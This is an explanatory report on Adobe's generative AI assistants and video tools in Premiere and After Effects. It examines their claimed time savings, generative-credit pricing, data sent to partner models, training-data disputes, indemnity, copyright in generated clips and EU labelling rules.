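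Most published failures of Adobe's new tools involve generated video and sound, such as the squealing tyres in the rally demonstration. The assistants may have fewer reported faults only because fewer people have published tests of them. An editor can better judge an assistant by giving it a copy of a finished project and a job whose correct result is already known, such as sorting clips that a colleague has sorted by hand.

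### Do hours become minutes?

In its September announcement, Adobe said that the After Effects assistant can turn "work that often takes hours into minutes". ProVideo Coalition (2026) repeated a more specific claim, that the assistant needs only minutes to index a project and solve technical problems, work that takes hours by hand. Adobe's announcement gives no timings, sample projects or error rates to support either claim.

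How much time the assistant saves depends on how long the editor spends checking and correcting its work. As an illustration, suppose renaming the 140 bakery clips by hand takes 30 seconds each, or 70 minutes in total. If the assistant needs five minutes and the editor checks each new name in five seconds, the job takes about 17 minutes. If 14 names are wrong and each takes 30 seconds to fix, it takes about 24 minutes, which still saves about two thirds of the time.

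The editor could save more time by checking only 14 of the clips, chosen at random. But if seven of the 140 names were wrong, the sample would miss all seven almost half the time. That may be acceptable for colour labels, but it probably isn't for names that a sound editor will use to find the original recordings.

The assistant may save more time on expressions, especially for people who can't write them. The ProVideo Coalition reviewer, who admitted knowing little about expressions, thought AI could help with them. An artist who doesn't know JavaScript could spend an afternoon learning enough to build the collage rig, but can check the assistant's version within seconds by seeing whether the photos wobble. An expert who can type the six lines from memory saves much less time.

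Rough assemblies are harder to check because the most serious mistake may be an omission. An editor who hasn't gone through the material can judge whether the assistant's assembly makes sense, but not whether it left out the best answer. For a documentary with six hours of interviews, the transcript runs to 54,000 words at 150 words a minute, and takes about three and a half hours to read at 250 words a minute. A careful editor still needs to spend that time, even if the assembly is ready in minutes.

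### Where creative decisions begin

Adobe also promises that users remain in "complete creative control", choosing what to hand off and what to refine. In an Adobe survey of more than 16,000 creatives, 85 per cent said the final creative decision should remain theirs, according to RedShark News. The headline of Pennington's interview with Knoblach presents AI as a workflow assistant, not a creative director.

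The promise holds in the sense that the editor decides whether to use the assistant, can reject or change its edits, and decides what to deliver. The edits remain in the history even when permission requests are turned off.

But Adobe's task list goes beyond clerical work to include rough assemblies and colour grading, and according to its FAQ the assistant can assemble a "first cut". ProVideo Coalition reported in June that an editor can also ask the assistant what to do next in an edit. Choosing which answer opens a film, or how warm a room should look, is a creative decision even when someone can change it later.

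How creative a task is depends on how much the editor leaves the assistant to decide. An editor who selects eight answers and asks for a stringout in the order they were filmed has already made the important choices. If the editor instead asks for "an emotional two-minute cut" from all the interviews, the assistant has to decide what is emotional, which answers to keep and where each one ends. Matching the exposure of one shot to another has a fairly clear target, while "make the bakery feel nostalgic" leaves most of the color grade to the assistant.

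Having final approval is also not quite the same as choosing the takes. Suppose the baker tells the story of the family's first oven twice, once fluently and once with a long pause before the grandfather's name. An assistant working mainly from transcripts may choose the fluent version because the words are clearer. The editor can replace it with the other take, but has to watch both to decide which is better.

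## What generation costs in credits

Adobe charges generative credits for generated media and some cloud audio tools. A subscription includes a monthly allowance, and each generation uses part of it. Allowances vary so much between plans that one Premiere user can make dozens of video clips a month and another can't make any.

### Allowances and plans

Adobe's *Generative credits FAQ*, dated 27 November 2026, divides features into standard and premium, which both use the same type of credit. Standard features, such as Generative Fill in Photoshop, mostly cost one credit each. Premium features, including video generation and all partner models, need more computing power and cost more. Several plans offer unlimited standard generations, but these are of little use to a video editor because Adobe's *Creative Cloud Generative AI features* lists no standard features for Premiere.

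Unused credits expire each month when the new allowance arrives. Someone with two Adobe subscriptions gets both allowances and can spend them in any of the programs.

The table shows US prices before tax. Adobe's *Changes to Creative Cloud for individuals plans including students and teachers plans* gives the prices of the two Creative Cloud bundles. The Premiere price comes from *All Adobe Creative Cloud Plans & Pricing* and the Firefly prices from *All Adobe Firefly Plans & Pricing*, both on the price-tracking site CostBench. The first three prices assume an annual contract with monthly payments.

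| Plan | Price a month | Credits a month | Includes Premiere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premiere only | $22.99 | 25 (500 for those who subscribed before 17 June 2025) | Yes |
| Creative Cloud Standard | $54.99 | 25 | Yes |
| Creative Cloud Pro | $69.99 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Firefly Standard | $9.99 | 2,000 | No |
| Firefly Pro | $19.99 | 4,000 | No |
| Firefly Pro Plus | $49.99 | 10,000 | No |
| Firefly Premium | $199.99 | 50,000 | No |

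Adobe discounted Creative Cloud Pro by 57 per cent in November, according to TechRadar's *Adobe's Black Friday sale cuts the price of Creative Cloud Pro*.

An editor who needs only Premiere can add a Firefly plan to it. Premiere with Firefly Pro costs $42.98 a month, $27 less than Creative Cloud Pro, and provides about as many credits (4,025). Adobe also sells add-on plans of 2,000 to 50,000 credits a month.

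The rules for the Premiere-only plan changed during 2026. In April, Adobe's *Generative credits FAQ* listed 25 credits for new subscribers, usable only on standard features, plus two free trial video generations. The November version keeps the 25 credits but lets new subscribers spend them on premium features. Adobe's October page on plan changes still shows Creative Cloud Standard without premium features, but the FAQ is newer.

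The change makes little practical difference to video. The lowest rate Adobe lists for a video model in Premiere is 10 credits a second, at 360p, so 25 credits would cover two and a half seconds. Adobe offers the two trial videos on plans without premium access, so a Premiere-only subscriber may even have lost them.

In the November FAQ, the ordinary Premiere-only plan for teams still has only standard access. Creative Cloud Pro for teams gives each user 4,000 credits, but colleagues can't use each other's leftover credits. Some large customers can buy shared credits, which users draw on after using up their own.

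### Rates for video in Premiere

The table gives credits per second of generated video. The Firefly rates date from 27 November 2026 and the others from Adobe's partner-model page of 4 December. Adobe marks some rates as available "for a limited time" without giving an end date.

| Model | 720p | 1080p | 4K | Limited-time rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefly | 50 | 100 | None listed | No |
| Veo 3.1, with or without sound | 50 | 50 | None listed | Yes |
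| Veo 3.1 Fast, with or without sound | 20 | 20 | None listed | Yes |
| Kling 2.5 Turbo | None listed | 15 | None listed | No |
| Kling 3.0, silent | 20 | 25 | None listed | No |
| Kling 3.0, with sound | 25 | 35 | None listed | No |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | 20–30 | 25–40 | None listed | No |
| Luma Ray2 | 50 | 100 | 150 | No |
| Luma Ray3 | 100 | 125 | 150 | No |
| Luma Ray3, high dynamic range | 300 | 375 | 450 | No |
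| Luma Ray3.14 | 40 | 80 | 100 | Yes |
| Luma Ray3.14 HDR | 120 | 240 | 275 | Yes |
| Seedance 2.0 | 90 | 180 | None listed | No |

Adobe doesn't state the unit for the two Ray3.14 models, but the figures fit the rest of the list if they are also per second. Kling 3.0 Omni has a range of rates because it costs more credits when it works from reference material or is used in Firefly's video editor. Adobe lists a rate for Gemini Omni Flash 1.2 but not for the older version in Premiere.

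Adobe warns that the rates apply only in the latest version of each app and may vary, so the figure in Premiere's task bar is more reliable.

### The cost of a usable shot

At the listed rates, a five-second 1080p clip costs 500 credits with Firefly, 250 with Veo 3.1 and 125 with Kling 3.0 (without audio). A monthly allowance of 4,000 credits would cover 8, 16 or 32 such clips.

The first attempt may not be good enough, and each new attempt uses the full number of credits. If each usable shot takes four attempts, the same allowance yields two shots with Firefly, four with Veo or eight with Kling. Four is an assumption, since the published reviews give no success rates. A model that uses half as many credits per attempt will still use more per usable shot if it needs more than twice as many attempts.

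The $9.99 Firefly Standard plan includes 2,000 credits, so each credit costs about half a cent. At that rate, a five-second Firefly clip costs $2.50, or $10 for four attempts. The equivalent figures are $1.25 and $5 for Veo, and about 62 cents and $2.50 for Kling. These figures assume the editor uses the whole allowance. An editor who uses only half of it each month pays twice as much per clip.

Fixed clip lengths can raise the cost. Google's own service limits Veo 3.1 clips to four, six or eight seconds. If Premiere does the same, a five-second gap would need a six-second clip, which costs 300 credits, and 4,000 credits would buy 13 clips instead of 16. The three-second shot of the baker's hands would need a four-second clip, which costs 200 credits.

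Testing ideas as still images can save credits. In Premiere, Google's Gemini 3.1 image model costs 20 credits for a small or medium image at its current limited-time rate. An editor could try four compositions for 80 credits and use the best as the first frame of a six-second Veo clip, for a total of 380 credits, compared with 1,200 for four Veo clips. The movement in the single clip may still go wrong.

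Testing at a low resolution saves credits with some models too. Five seconds from Firefly cost 100 credits at 540p, a fifth of the 1080p price. The full-resolution version may come out differently, though. Veo currently costs the same at 720p and 1080p, so a lower-resolution test saves nothing.

### Sound, music and audio repair

Sound costs much less. Adobe's November FAQ gives these rates for Premiere's audio tools:

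| Tool | Rate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generate Sound Effects | 10 credits per generation | A slap of dough: 10 |
| Generate Soundscape | 30 credits per generation | A one-minute scene in four 15-second parts: 120 |
| Generate Music | 20 credits per minute | A two-minute guitar piece: 40 |
| Enhance Audio | 2 credits per minute | A 40-minute interview: 80 |
| Separate Crosstalk | 1 credit per second | An 11-second interruption: 11 |

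Sound effects were in the regular version of Premiere from September 2026, while the other four tools were in public beta until November. The FAQ doesn't specify whether "per generation" covers all four variations of a sound effect, but that is the natural reading, and users can confirm it in the task bar.

A Premiere-only subscriber can make two sound effects with 25 credits, but cannot make a soundscape. With the larger allowances, sound will rarely exhaust the balance unless an editor uses Separate Crosstalk. Running it on an entire 40-minute interview would take 2,400 credits, so editors have a financial as well as a practical reason to isolate the overlapping passage first.

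Generating picture and sound separately can also be cheaper. Five seconds of 1080p video from Kling 3.0 cost 175 credits with sound, while a silent clip and one separate sound effect together cost 135. The editor can then replace the effect without paying for the picture again.

### How Adobe charges for the assistants

Adobe first let people use its assistants for free, up to a daily limit. When the Firefly web assistant entered public beta in April 2026, RedShark News reported that Adobe was giving users daily credits they could spend only in the assistant. In July, Adobe described free daily use of its assistants as an offer "for a limited time period".

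In September, Adobe announced in its *Firefly AI Assistant FAQ* that certain actions in the web assistant would use paying customers' credits from 1 October. By 10 November, Adobe had a similar rule for the After Effects assistant, which uses credits for "most AI-powered creative actions". Adobe says that in Premiere, using the assistant and generating media with it both use credits.

Users can't easily tell in advance what a request will cost. The FAQ's table of rates doesn't list the assistants. After Effects shows the charge only after an action, when the user hovers over a credits icon, and Adobe calls the rates "introductory". The current version of Adobe's *Firefly AI Assistant FAQ* gives one example, an edited black-and-white portrait that used five credits. At that rate, a Premiere-only subscriber would have enough credits for five actions a month, though the desktop assistants may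 charge differently.

It is also unclear whether clerical work, such as renaming a layer, uses credits. The After Effects page refers to "generating and editing content", which might not include it. The wording for Premiere is broader and could cover any request. An editor with many clips to rename could ask the assistant to rename ten first and check whether the credit balance changes.

Requiring approval before generative actions in Premiere prevents spending several hundred credits on an unwanted video clip, but using the assistant may still incur smaller charges.

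### Complaints about unexpected charges

Customers complained about credits on Adobe's forum well before the September release. Most of their posts are about the Firefly web app, but Premiere uses the same credits. The posts don't show how common these problems are, since satisfied customers have little reason to write.

Several complaints arise because clips cost more credits at higher resolutions than the advertised number of clips assumes. In *Firefly PRO charging me 500 credits to create image to video* (2025), a customer with 7,000 credits expected 70 five-second clips at 100 credits each, but each one cost 500. Another user suggested that the customer had chosen 1080p, while the advertised figure assumed 540p.

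Adobe's October page on plan changes still advertises that 4,000 credits make "up to 40 5-second videos". With Firefly, that is correct only at 540p, and at 1080p the number is eight. Few editors would want to put 540p footage in a Full HD film, so the 1080p figure is more useful.

In *Issue with Credits Usage*, Ahadova (2025) reported that two seven-second videos used up 750 credits. A volunteer replied that this was quite possible and showed a five-second generation priced at 2,250 credits, which matches the current rate for 4K high-dynamic-range video from Luma's Ray3. The volunteer added that the cost appears to the left of the Generate button.

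Adobe gives the same answer for Premiere, where the task bar "always shows how many credits the current combination will use". This meets a request from the forum user Oliver27925353g2cd, who asked in April 2025 to see and accept the cost before generating. Editors can now see the price of a single clip in advance, but not how many attempts a shot will take.

In *Unlimited?*, cambuston (2026) asked for credits back after some Firefly videos failed to load and others showed distorted bodies or duplicated figures. An Adobe community manager replied that credits are returned automatically when a generation fails with an error, but that Adobe doesn't refund unwanted results. According to the November FAQ, most refunds take minutes, but a refund for a video can take up to 24 hours.

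Other customers object to paying for credits on top of a subscription. Noel Orridge, writing on Adobe's behalf, told aaran_9908 in *Charged for AI generation now* that credits reflect the high cost of running the models and let Adobe offer such features without significantly raising the base price for everyone.

This argument has some force, because an editor who never generates video shouldn't have to pay for those who do. But Adobe raised the price of its full bundle in 2025 and justified the increase partly with more generative credits. Customers can avoid the higher price by choosing Creative Cloud Standard, which costs $15 less a month but has only 25 credits. *Credits* (2026), written by a freelancer, complains about this choice and calls the Pro plan unaffordable for many independent professionals.

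### Adobe as a broker of models

Digital Production called Adobe a "model broker" and noted that it was "centralizing the routing and accounting" of AI generation. Premiere accepts only Adobe's credits, so a studio can't use its own contract with Google or Kuaishou there. It must either pay Adobe as well or generate the clip elsewhere and import it. Credits also make prices harder to compare, because editors have to convert them to money before checking them against the model maker's rates.

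At Adobe's current rates for 1080p video, its own Firefly model costs twice as much as Veo 3.1 and four times as much as Kling 3.0 without audio. An editor who chooses Firefly for its licensed training data therefore pays more.

Adobe can change these rates at any time. If it ended Veo's limited-time rate and charged 100 credits a second, as it does for Firefly, the same allowance would cover half as many Veo clips. Adobe also withdraws partner models when few people use them, their quality is disappointing, or their makers stop supporting them. A studio quoting for a long project may want to record the rates it used and budget for a possible change of model.

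## Data sent to the cloud, rights in the output, and labelling

To generate a shot of hands kneading dough, Premiere uploads the prompt and any reference frames. Adobe describes these in its July FAQ as the minimum a model needs. The rest of the footage can stay on the editor's disk.

The sound tools need other material. A voice recording that guides a sound effect has to reach Adobe's audio model, and Generate Soundscape uses up to 15 seconds of video. Separate Crosstalk uploads the recorded speech, which would be far more sensitive than a text prompt if the interviewee were a whistleblower.

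### The route to a partner's model

Adobe (2026) describes the data's route in a security fact sheet for enterprise customers. The program sends the prompt and references to an Adobe service called the Partner Gateway, which checks the user's credits and forwards the material to the company hosting the model. That company generates the clip and returns it to the gateway. The gateway then attaches Content Credentials, signed metadata about how the clip was made, and sends it to the user's program.

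The fact sheet dates from March 2026, before the Generative Media Tool appeared, and uses Photoshop and Illustrator as its examples. Premiere probably sends data the same way. If the editor picks Firefly, the material stays within Adobe's own service, because Adobe hosts the Firefly models itself (Adobe, 2025).

By default, Adobe keeps the output, prompt, settings and reference images in the user's generation history in the cloud. Wherever the user lives, Adobe processes Firefly input in US data centres and may store it there. The gateway keeps no copy of a reference image, but according to the fact sheet, the partner may store input, output or both in another location. If an editor deletes a sensitive reference image from the project folder, Adobe and the partner may each still have a copy.

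### The promise not to train on customers' material

In its General Terms of Use, Adobe (2025) commits not to train generative AI on customers' files, whether stored on their own computers or in Adobe's cloud, unless customers submit them for sale on Adobe Stock. According to its partner-model page, Adobe offers a partner model only if the developer or hosting platform agrees by contract not to train on customers' content.

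The page doesn't reproduce those contracts, so a customer can't read how long a partner may keep a file or what happens if the partner breaks the agreement. Runway's public terms let the company train on what its users upload and generate. In *Training on Prompt Data with Partner Models*, a thread on Adobe's forum, one customer doubted that Runway had built a separate system for requests from Adobe (Alluring_artistry6286, 2025). The thread ends with a community manager promising to ask the product team.

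The terms for partner models are clearer for enterprise customers, because Adobe treats these models as part of its own service under the customer's existing agreement. For individuals, Adobe's General Terms say the use of third-party services is "solely between you and the third party", and its generative AI terms apply that clause to partner models. Individual customers therefore have Adobe's public promise about training, but their contract refers them to the other company's terms.

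A ban on training doesn't prevent storage either, and anything a company stores can leak. For unreleased footage, that may be the greater worry.

Under Adobe's General Terms, anyone using a beta version agrees that Adobe may analyse their content, including by human review, even if they have opted out of data collection elsewhere. The only way to refuse is to stop using the beta. This applied to editors who tried the music, soundscape or assistant features between September and November 2026, and it still applies to Generative Remove. In the regular version, Adobe limits human review of cloud files to cases such as support requests, public posts and material that someone has flagged as illegal.

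### Models that send files to Kuaishou and ByteDance

Adobe discloses separately that using six Chinese-developed models "requires sending your prompts and reference files to the companies that developed them". Three of the six are in Premiere: Kuaishou's Kling 3.0 and Kling 3.0 Omni, and ByteDance's Seedance 2.0.

Adobe says contracts and technical safeguards protect this data and keep the transfers lawful. It names European privacy law and a US Justice Department rule that restricts bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive data to countries including China. The page doesn't describe the safeguards. Kling 2.5 Turbo, which is also in Premiere, isn't among the six. It may run on another company's servers, but Adobe doesn't explain the omission.

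Adobe limits "Chinese models like Kling" to individual subscribers and excludes team and enterprise plans, according to its *Generate videos using Kling*, updated in June 2026. In *Administrator cannot access Kling 3.0 despite active Firefly Premium credits*, teatr_7333 asked how to switch the model on, and Adobe's staff replied that no such setting existed. In July, they gave FajarShalaa (2026) a similar answer about Seedance 2.0 in *为何用不了* (roughly, "Why can't I use it?").

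The partner-model page of 4 December neither repeats nor withdraws the restriction. It probably still applies, and a company can check this in the model menu on a staff account.

The restriction depends on the editor's account, not the footage. If a studio hires a freelance editor to cut a trailer for an unreleased film, staff on the studio's business plan can't send a frame of the lead actor to Kuaishou through Premiere, but the freelancer on an individual plan can, using the eyedropper and one click. A studio that wants to prevent this has to prohibit it in the freelancer's contract or provide a business account for the job.

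Some enterprise plans let administrators choose which partner models each user can use. An editor without those controls can reduce the exposure by using Firefly, writing a prompt without reference frames, or sampling a still that reveals nothing sensitive. A frame of an empty worktop shows the bakery's light and colours just as well as one with the baker in it.

### What "commercially safe" refers to

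Adobe (2025) launched its Firefly video model as the "industry's first commercially safe AI video generation model". The phrase has no fixed legal meaning. Adobe bases the claim mainly on its use of licensed and public domain training material, and says in its commitments to creators that it pays the Adobe Stock contributors whose work it uses.

Adobe's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which the EU's AI Act requires, gives the most detailed account of the training data. It covers Firefly Video Model 2, which reached the EU market on 20 August 2026 and is probably the version that Premiere users now get. Adobe trained the model on more than a billion images and between 10,000 and a million hours of video.

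The video came from stock libraries, purchased datasets, and crews Adobe commissioned to film new material under licence. Adobe also used images under permissive Creative Commons licences. It searched photo-hosting, museum and educational sites for limited amounts of freely usable material, but ran no web crawlers. Some of the training data was synthetic, made with Firefly Image Model 5, unreleased Adobe models, and outside suppliers' own tools.

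The summary supports Adobe's central claim, but it also shows that the short version, "licensed and public domain", leaves things out, such as AI-made images from suppliers' models. The summary doesn't name the companies that sold Adobe their datasets, so outsiders can't check the licences.

As with music, a clip can resemble someone else's work even if the model was trained on licensed data. The risk is greater if the prompt refers to a protected character or a trademark, or a reference frame shows one. If a film poster hangs behind the baker in the sampled still, the model may reproduce something close to it. Adobe's terms make the user responsible for such inputs.

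### Who pays if someone sues

Adobe's indemnity for Firefly covers claims over copyright, trademarks, privacy, and publicity rights (a person's control over commercial use of their name or likeness). It applies only to team customers on the Pro Plus plan and enterprise customers on an Edition 4 plan that includes it.

The October 2024 list of features covered by Adobe's indemnity has only image tools, and covers them only in certain programs. These include Photoshop, InDesign and Lightroom, but not Premiere. The indemnity also excludes beta features and other companies' models. Unless Adobe has since extended the list or agreed otherwise in a customer's contract, the indemnity does not cover a Firefly clip made in Premiere, even if Adobe calls the model "commercially safe".

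The indemnity also excludes claims arising from a reference image that would have infringed on its own. The customer has to report a claim promptly and let Adobe control the defence.

Adobe's protection once excluded all partner models. Since May 2026, it has covered image and video models from Google and OpenAI on certain enterprise licences, such as Creative Cloud Edition 4 with Premium Stock (Adobe, 2026). Veo 3.1 is a Google video model, so an eligible company that uses it to generate a clip in Premiere may have protection that it lacks for a Firefly clip, contrary to what the marketing would lead a customer to expect.

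Adobe's *Creative Partner Model Supplemental Coverage* (2026) limits the exception. The exception covers lawsuits claiming that unmodified output infringes copyright or patents, or misuses a trade secret. It excludes claims based on the customer's own input, on trademark problems in commercial use, or on combining the output with other material. As with generated music, ordinary editing could easily take a clip outside this cover. The exclusion for combined material applies only "to the extent" that the claim arises from the combination, so an unmodified clip placed among other shots might still be covered.

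| Model in Premiere | Who receives the prompt and frames | Business plans | Indemnity from Adobe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefly | Adobe | Available | No video feature on the October 2024 list |
| Veo 3.1 | Adobe, then the model's host | Depends on the plan | On certain enterprise licences |
| Luma models | Adobe, then the model's host | Depends on the plan | None listed |
| Kling 3.0 and 3.0 Omni | Adobe, then Kuaishou | Excluded in mid-2026 | None listed |
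| Seedance 2.0 | Adobe, then ByteDance | Excluded in mid-2026 | None listed |

For everything without cover, Adobe makes the customer "responsible for determining whether a partner model is appropriate". Adobe doesn't verify the partners' statements about testing their models for harm and bias.

Creative Bloq's *Adobe claims its AI tools are 'commercially safe'* argued in 2025 that offering partner models alongside Firefly undermined Adobe's main selling point. Adobe's spokesperson replied that customers who want commercially safe content use partner models to explore ideas and switch to Firefly for production. It is harder to keep those stages separate in Premiere, because a test clip from Kling is already in the sequence that the editor will export, and someone has to remember to replace it.

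### Disputes over how Adobe trained its models

In April 2024, Bloomberg reported that Adobe had trained Firefly partly on AI-generated images that contributors had submitted to Adobe Stock, including some made with Midjourney, a competitor. Adobe said that AI-generated images made up about 5 per cent of the training images, and that its moderators check every Stock submission for trademarks, recognisable characters and similar problems.

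Such checks can remove a recognizable cartoon character, but they can't establish what Midjourney was trained on. Artists and film studios have sued Midjourney over its training. Adobe had permission from the people who uploaded the pictures, but some of the styles Firefly can reproduce may have come indirectly from work whose makers gave no permission.

PetaPixel's *He Tried to Stop Adobe From Training its AI* (2026) describes how a stock-library owner named Carter objected to Adobe's use of the library for training, and lost. Carter said that Adobe never asked permission or offered an opt-out, while telling the public that it respected creators' rights. Adobe says that a separate contributor agreement covers training on Stock material and that contributors receive payment for it. So "licensed" can mean that a contract permitted the use, even if no photographer specifically agreed to AI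 training.

In *Dorcus v. Adobe*, a proposed class action filed on 14 May 2026, the plaintiffs accuse Adobe of taking voiceprints from recordings to build Firefly without asking or paying the speakers. A voiceprint is a set of measurements that can identify a speaker, and the suit relies on an Illinois law that requires companies to get consent before collecting one. Common Dreams quotes the plaintiffs' charge that Adobe "built a mirage of commercial safety". According to Capitol News Illinois, the suit was one of nine that Chicago journalists, podcasters and voice actors brought against technology companies that week.

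The *Dorcus v Adobe Complaint* (2026) also alleges that Adobe collects a new voiceprint whenever a customer uses its voice technology. The passage concerns AI dubbing, which recreates a speaker's voice in another language. Humming into Generate Sound Effects is a different function, which needs the timing and energy of the performance but not the speaker's identity. Adobe's statements about copyright don't answer these allegations, because a company can hold a licence to a recording and still lack the consent that privacy law requires from the person speaking.

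Three other lawsuits against Adobe are less relevant to Premiere than their headlines suggest, because they concern SlimLM, a family of small language models. Three authors sued over pirated books: Elizabeth Lyon in December 2025, according to eWeek's *Adobe Faces First Major AI Copyright Lawsuit* (2025), Arthur Kleiner in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Adobe Hit With Copyright Suit Over Training AI on Pirated Books* (2026), and a plaintiff named Tanzer in May. The *Tanzer v Adobe Inc Complaint* (2026) contrasts SlimLM with Firefly, because Adobe licenses Firefly's training images and pays their creators.

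A fourth suit tries to connect the two. It was filed on 16 June 2026 on behalf of Adobe against its own executives, and alleges that the "commercially safe" statements about Firefly misled investors, according to the technology site Tech Jack Solutions. The site says the claim is based on a text dataset called SlimPajama. That dataset also features in the book cases, so the suit seems a weak argument against Firefly's video model. Adobe had not responded publicly when the site wrote about the suit.

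### ByteDance's disputes with Hollywood and YouTubers

In February 2026, the Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major Hollywood studios, sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter over Seedance and the company's image generator, Seedream. They signed an agreement on 17 August (*China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group*, Business Standard, 2026). *ByteDance agrees to reel in its AI models to protect Hollywood IPs* (Chen, 2026) describes it as a memorandum of understanding.

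ByteDance has added safeguards to Seedance since its copyright dispute with the MPA, according to TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026). Begeek's *ByteDance apaise Hollywood dans la bataille autour de l'IA générative* (2026) reports that the agreement also covers the company's other AI tools, including those in TikTok and the video editor CapCut, but that legal disputes over copyright continue.

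One of those battles is with YouTubers who accuse ByteDance of scraping millions of videos to train its video generators. In early October, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss their case. The judge found it plausible that the YouTubers had been harmed and that ByteDance had got around some of YouTube's technical protections, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*. At this stage, a judge decides only whether the claims could succeed if the alleged facts are true. MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026) names an older model, MagicVideo, as an example of what the suit covers, so the ruling doesn't settle how ByteDance trained Seedance.

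Adobe was offering Seedance 2.0 to individual customers in July, while the studios' complaint was unresolved. The August agreement makes the model less provocative to use, and its filters may block prompts for famous characters. But the agreement is between ByteDance and the studios' association, so it doesn't license an editor to use a studio's characters or provide a defence if a generated shot contains one.

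### Who owns a generated clip

As with music, Adobe leaves ownership of a generated clip to the customer. This is explicit in its licensing terms for businesses, which took effect on 31 July (Adobe, 2026). However, customers may not use generated clips to train or improve an AI system, so a studio can't train its own model on a library of Firefly shots.

Owning the output under a contract with Adobe is different from holding copyright in it, which is the right to stop everyone else from copying it. In its business terms, Adobe (2026) repeats its warning that the law may not protect the output. In the United States, copyright usually won't protect a clip that a model made from a prompt alone.

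American copyright requires a human author. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone don't give users enough control over today's generators to make the users authors of the result. A prompt conveys an idea, such as hands kneading dough in soft light, and the model determines how the picture expresses it. Repeated attempts don't change this. Jason Allen reported using at least 624 prompts to make his prize-winning Midjourney image, but in 2023 the Office refused to register it unless he gave up any claim to the AI-generated parts. Allen challenged the refusal in federal court in Colorado.

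The leading appeal decision is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, from March 2025. Stephen Thaler had applied to register a picture with a machine as its only author, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Copyright Office's refusal. Because Thaler had named no human author, the court didn't have to decide how much a person using AI as a tool must contribute to count as the author. The Supreme Court declined to take the case a year later.

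A film that contains generated shots can still have copyright. The Office protects human choices in selecting, arranging and modifying material. In 2023 it did so for a comic book with text and layout by a person and pictures from Midjourney. In the bakery film, the edit, the interview footage and the editor's changes are protected, but the three seconds of generated kneading probably aren't. A competitor could copy that shot for its own advert, but not the whole film. Anyone who registers the film should disclose any generated material that is more than trivial and exclude it from the claim.

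Reference frames may help an editor claim some copyright in a clip. If the editor's own photograph is the first frame and remains recognisable in the clip, the copyright in that photograph still applies, but it doesn't cover the movement and details that the model added. Elsewhere, protection depends on local law.

### What Content Credentials record

The AI badge on a generated clip exists only in the Premiere project, so viewers never see it. Content Credentials can accompany the exported file. They follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) and may record who made a file, which software edited it, and whether a camera or an AI model produced the material.

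The software calculates a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the content. It puts the hash in a record with the other details and signs the record with a cryptographic key. A checking tool later recalculates the hash and verifies the signature. If the hash matches and the signature is valid, the file and its record haven't changed since signing. The signature doesn't prove that the details were true, and a file without credentials may still contain AI-generated material.

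Clips from partner models come with credentials, and Knoblach told Pennington that Firefly clips do too. When the editor exports the finished film, Premiere attaches credentials to the new file. Adobe lists eight supported formats, including MP4, QuickTime MOV and WAV.

The editor can choose to include a verified name, links to social media accounts, and a request that AI developers not train on the film. Editors set these once on Adobe's Content Authenticity site, and a checkbox in the export window applies them. Metadata can't stop a developer from ignoring the request.

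It is less clear whether an editor can also switch off the record of AI use. The checkbox refers to the editor's preferences, and Adobe's Firefly product description says that any exported project containing a Firefly asset will carry credentials. But Adobe's guide to credentials in Premiere and Media Encoder tells users to "enable the Content Credentials section" before exporting, which suggests they can leave the whole section off. Exporting a short test and uploading it to Adobe's Inspect tool would show what the file contains.

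Adobe's terms forbid customers from removing credentials from generated material, but the credentials are easy to lose by accident. They are metadata stored alongside the picture in the file, so they are lost when a program writes a new file without copying them. Social networks often do this when they compress an upload, and a screen recording captures only the picture. Adobe's list of export formats that support credentials does not include MXF, which is common in broadcasting, so a programme may reach a television station without credentials even if the online version has them.

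Adobe calls the credentials "durable" and keeps copies on its own servers. A tool that recognises the picture, for instance from an invisible watermark, could in principle find the record again, but someone would have to think to check.

### EU labelling duties

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide a generator to mark its output in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect it as AI-generated. It also requires people and organisations that use AI professionally to tell the audience when they publish a deepfake. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered images, sound or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic.

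Both duties took effect on 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers gave providers of generators already on the market by then extra time to add the machine-readable marking. Adobe brought Firefly Video Model 2 to the EU on 20 August and the Generative Media Tool to the regular version of Premiere in September, so it probably can't use the extension for either.

Content Credentials may help Adobe meet the marking duty, but they are fragile because the metadata can be lost when a file is uploaded. The duty doesn't cover tools that assist with standard editing or leave the material substantially unchanged. Removing hum from the baker's voice would probably be exempt, while generating an entire shot would not.

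The duty to tell the audience falls on whoever uses the tool professionally. Hidden metadata doesn't satisfy it, because the notice must be clear to viewers by the time they first see the material. An invented desert behind a car may not count as a deepfake if it resembles no real place. The kneading shot is more likely to count, because it shows hands that viewers will take for the baker's, in a real shop, in a film presented as factual.

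For evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, the Act requires only a notice that doesn't spoil the viewing, such as a line in the credits. An interview on a bakery's website probably wouldn't qualify as fiction, so an editor publishing it in the EU would be safer adding a short caption to the shot itself.

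## Use in professional editing, effects on jobs, and rival software

A client may refuse the kneading shot even if the editor has paid to generate it and labeled it correctly. How often editors use the Generative Media Tool will therefore depend a good deal on who they work for.

### Social video, placeholders and network series

Scott Simmons, who tested the July beta for ProVideo Coalition, expects social media creators to use the tool all the time. Simmons thinks editors of network series probably won't use it at all, and that some may have been told not to. Simmons expects everyone else to fall somewhere in between, most likely using it for placeholders and quick b-roll.

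This forecast is based partly on Simmons's experience with Generative Extend, the older tool that lengthens existing shots. Simmons calls it useful but avoids it where possible, and has used it on real projects only a couple of times, when there was no better option. An editor who hesitates to add two generated seconds to the end of a real shot will probably hesitate more to use a fully generated one.

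That is one editor's habit, but the forecast is plausible because working conditions differ. Someone who publishes short videos several times a week often writes, shoots and approves them alone, and viewers see each shot briefly on a phone. A network series has a crew that can film a missing shot and lawyers who may object to a generated one.

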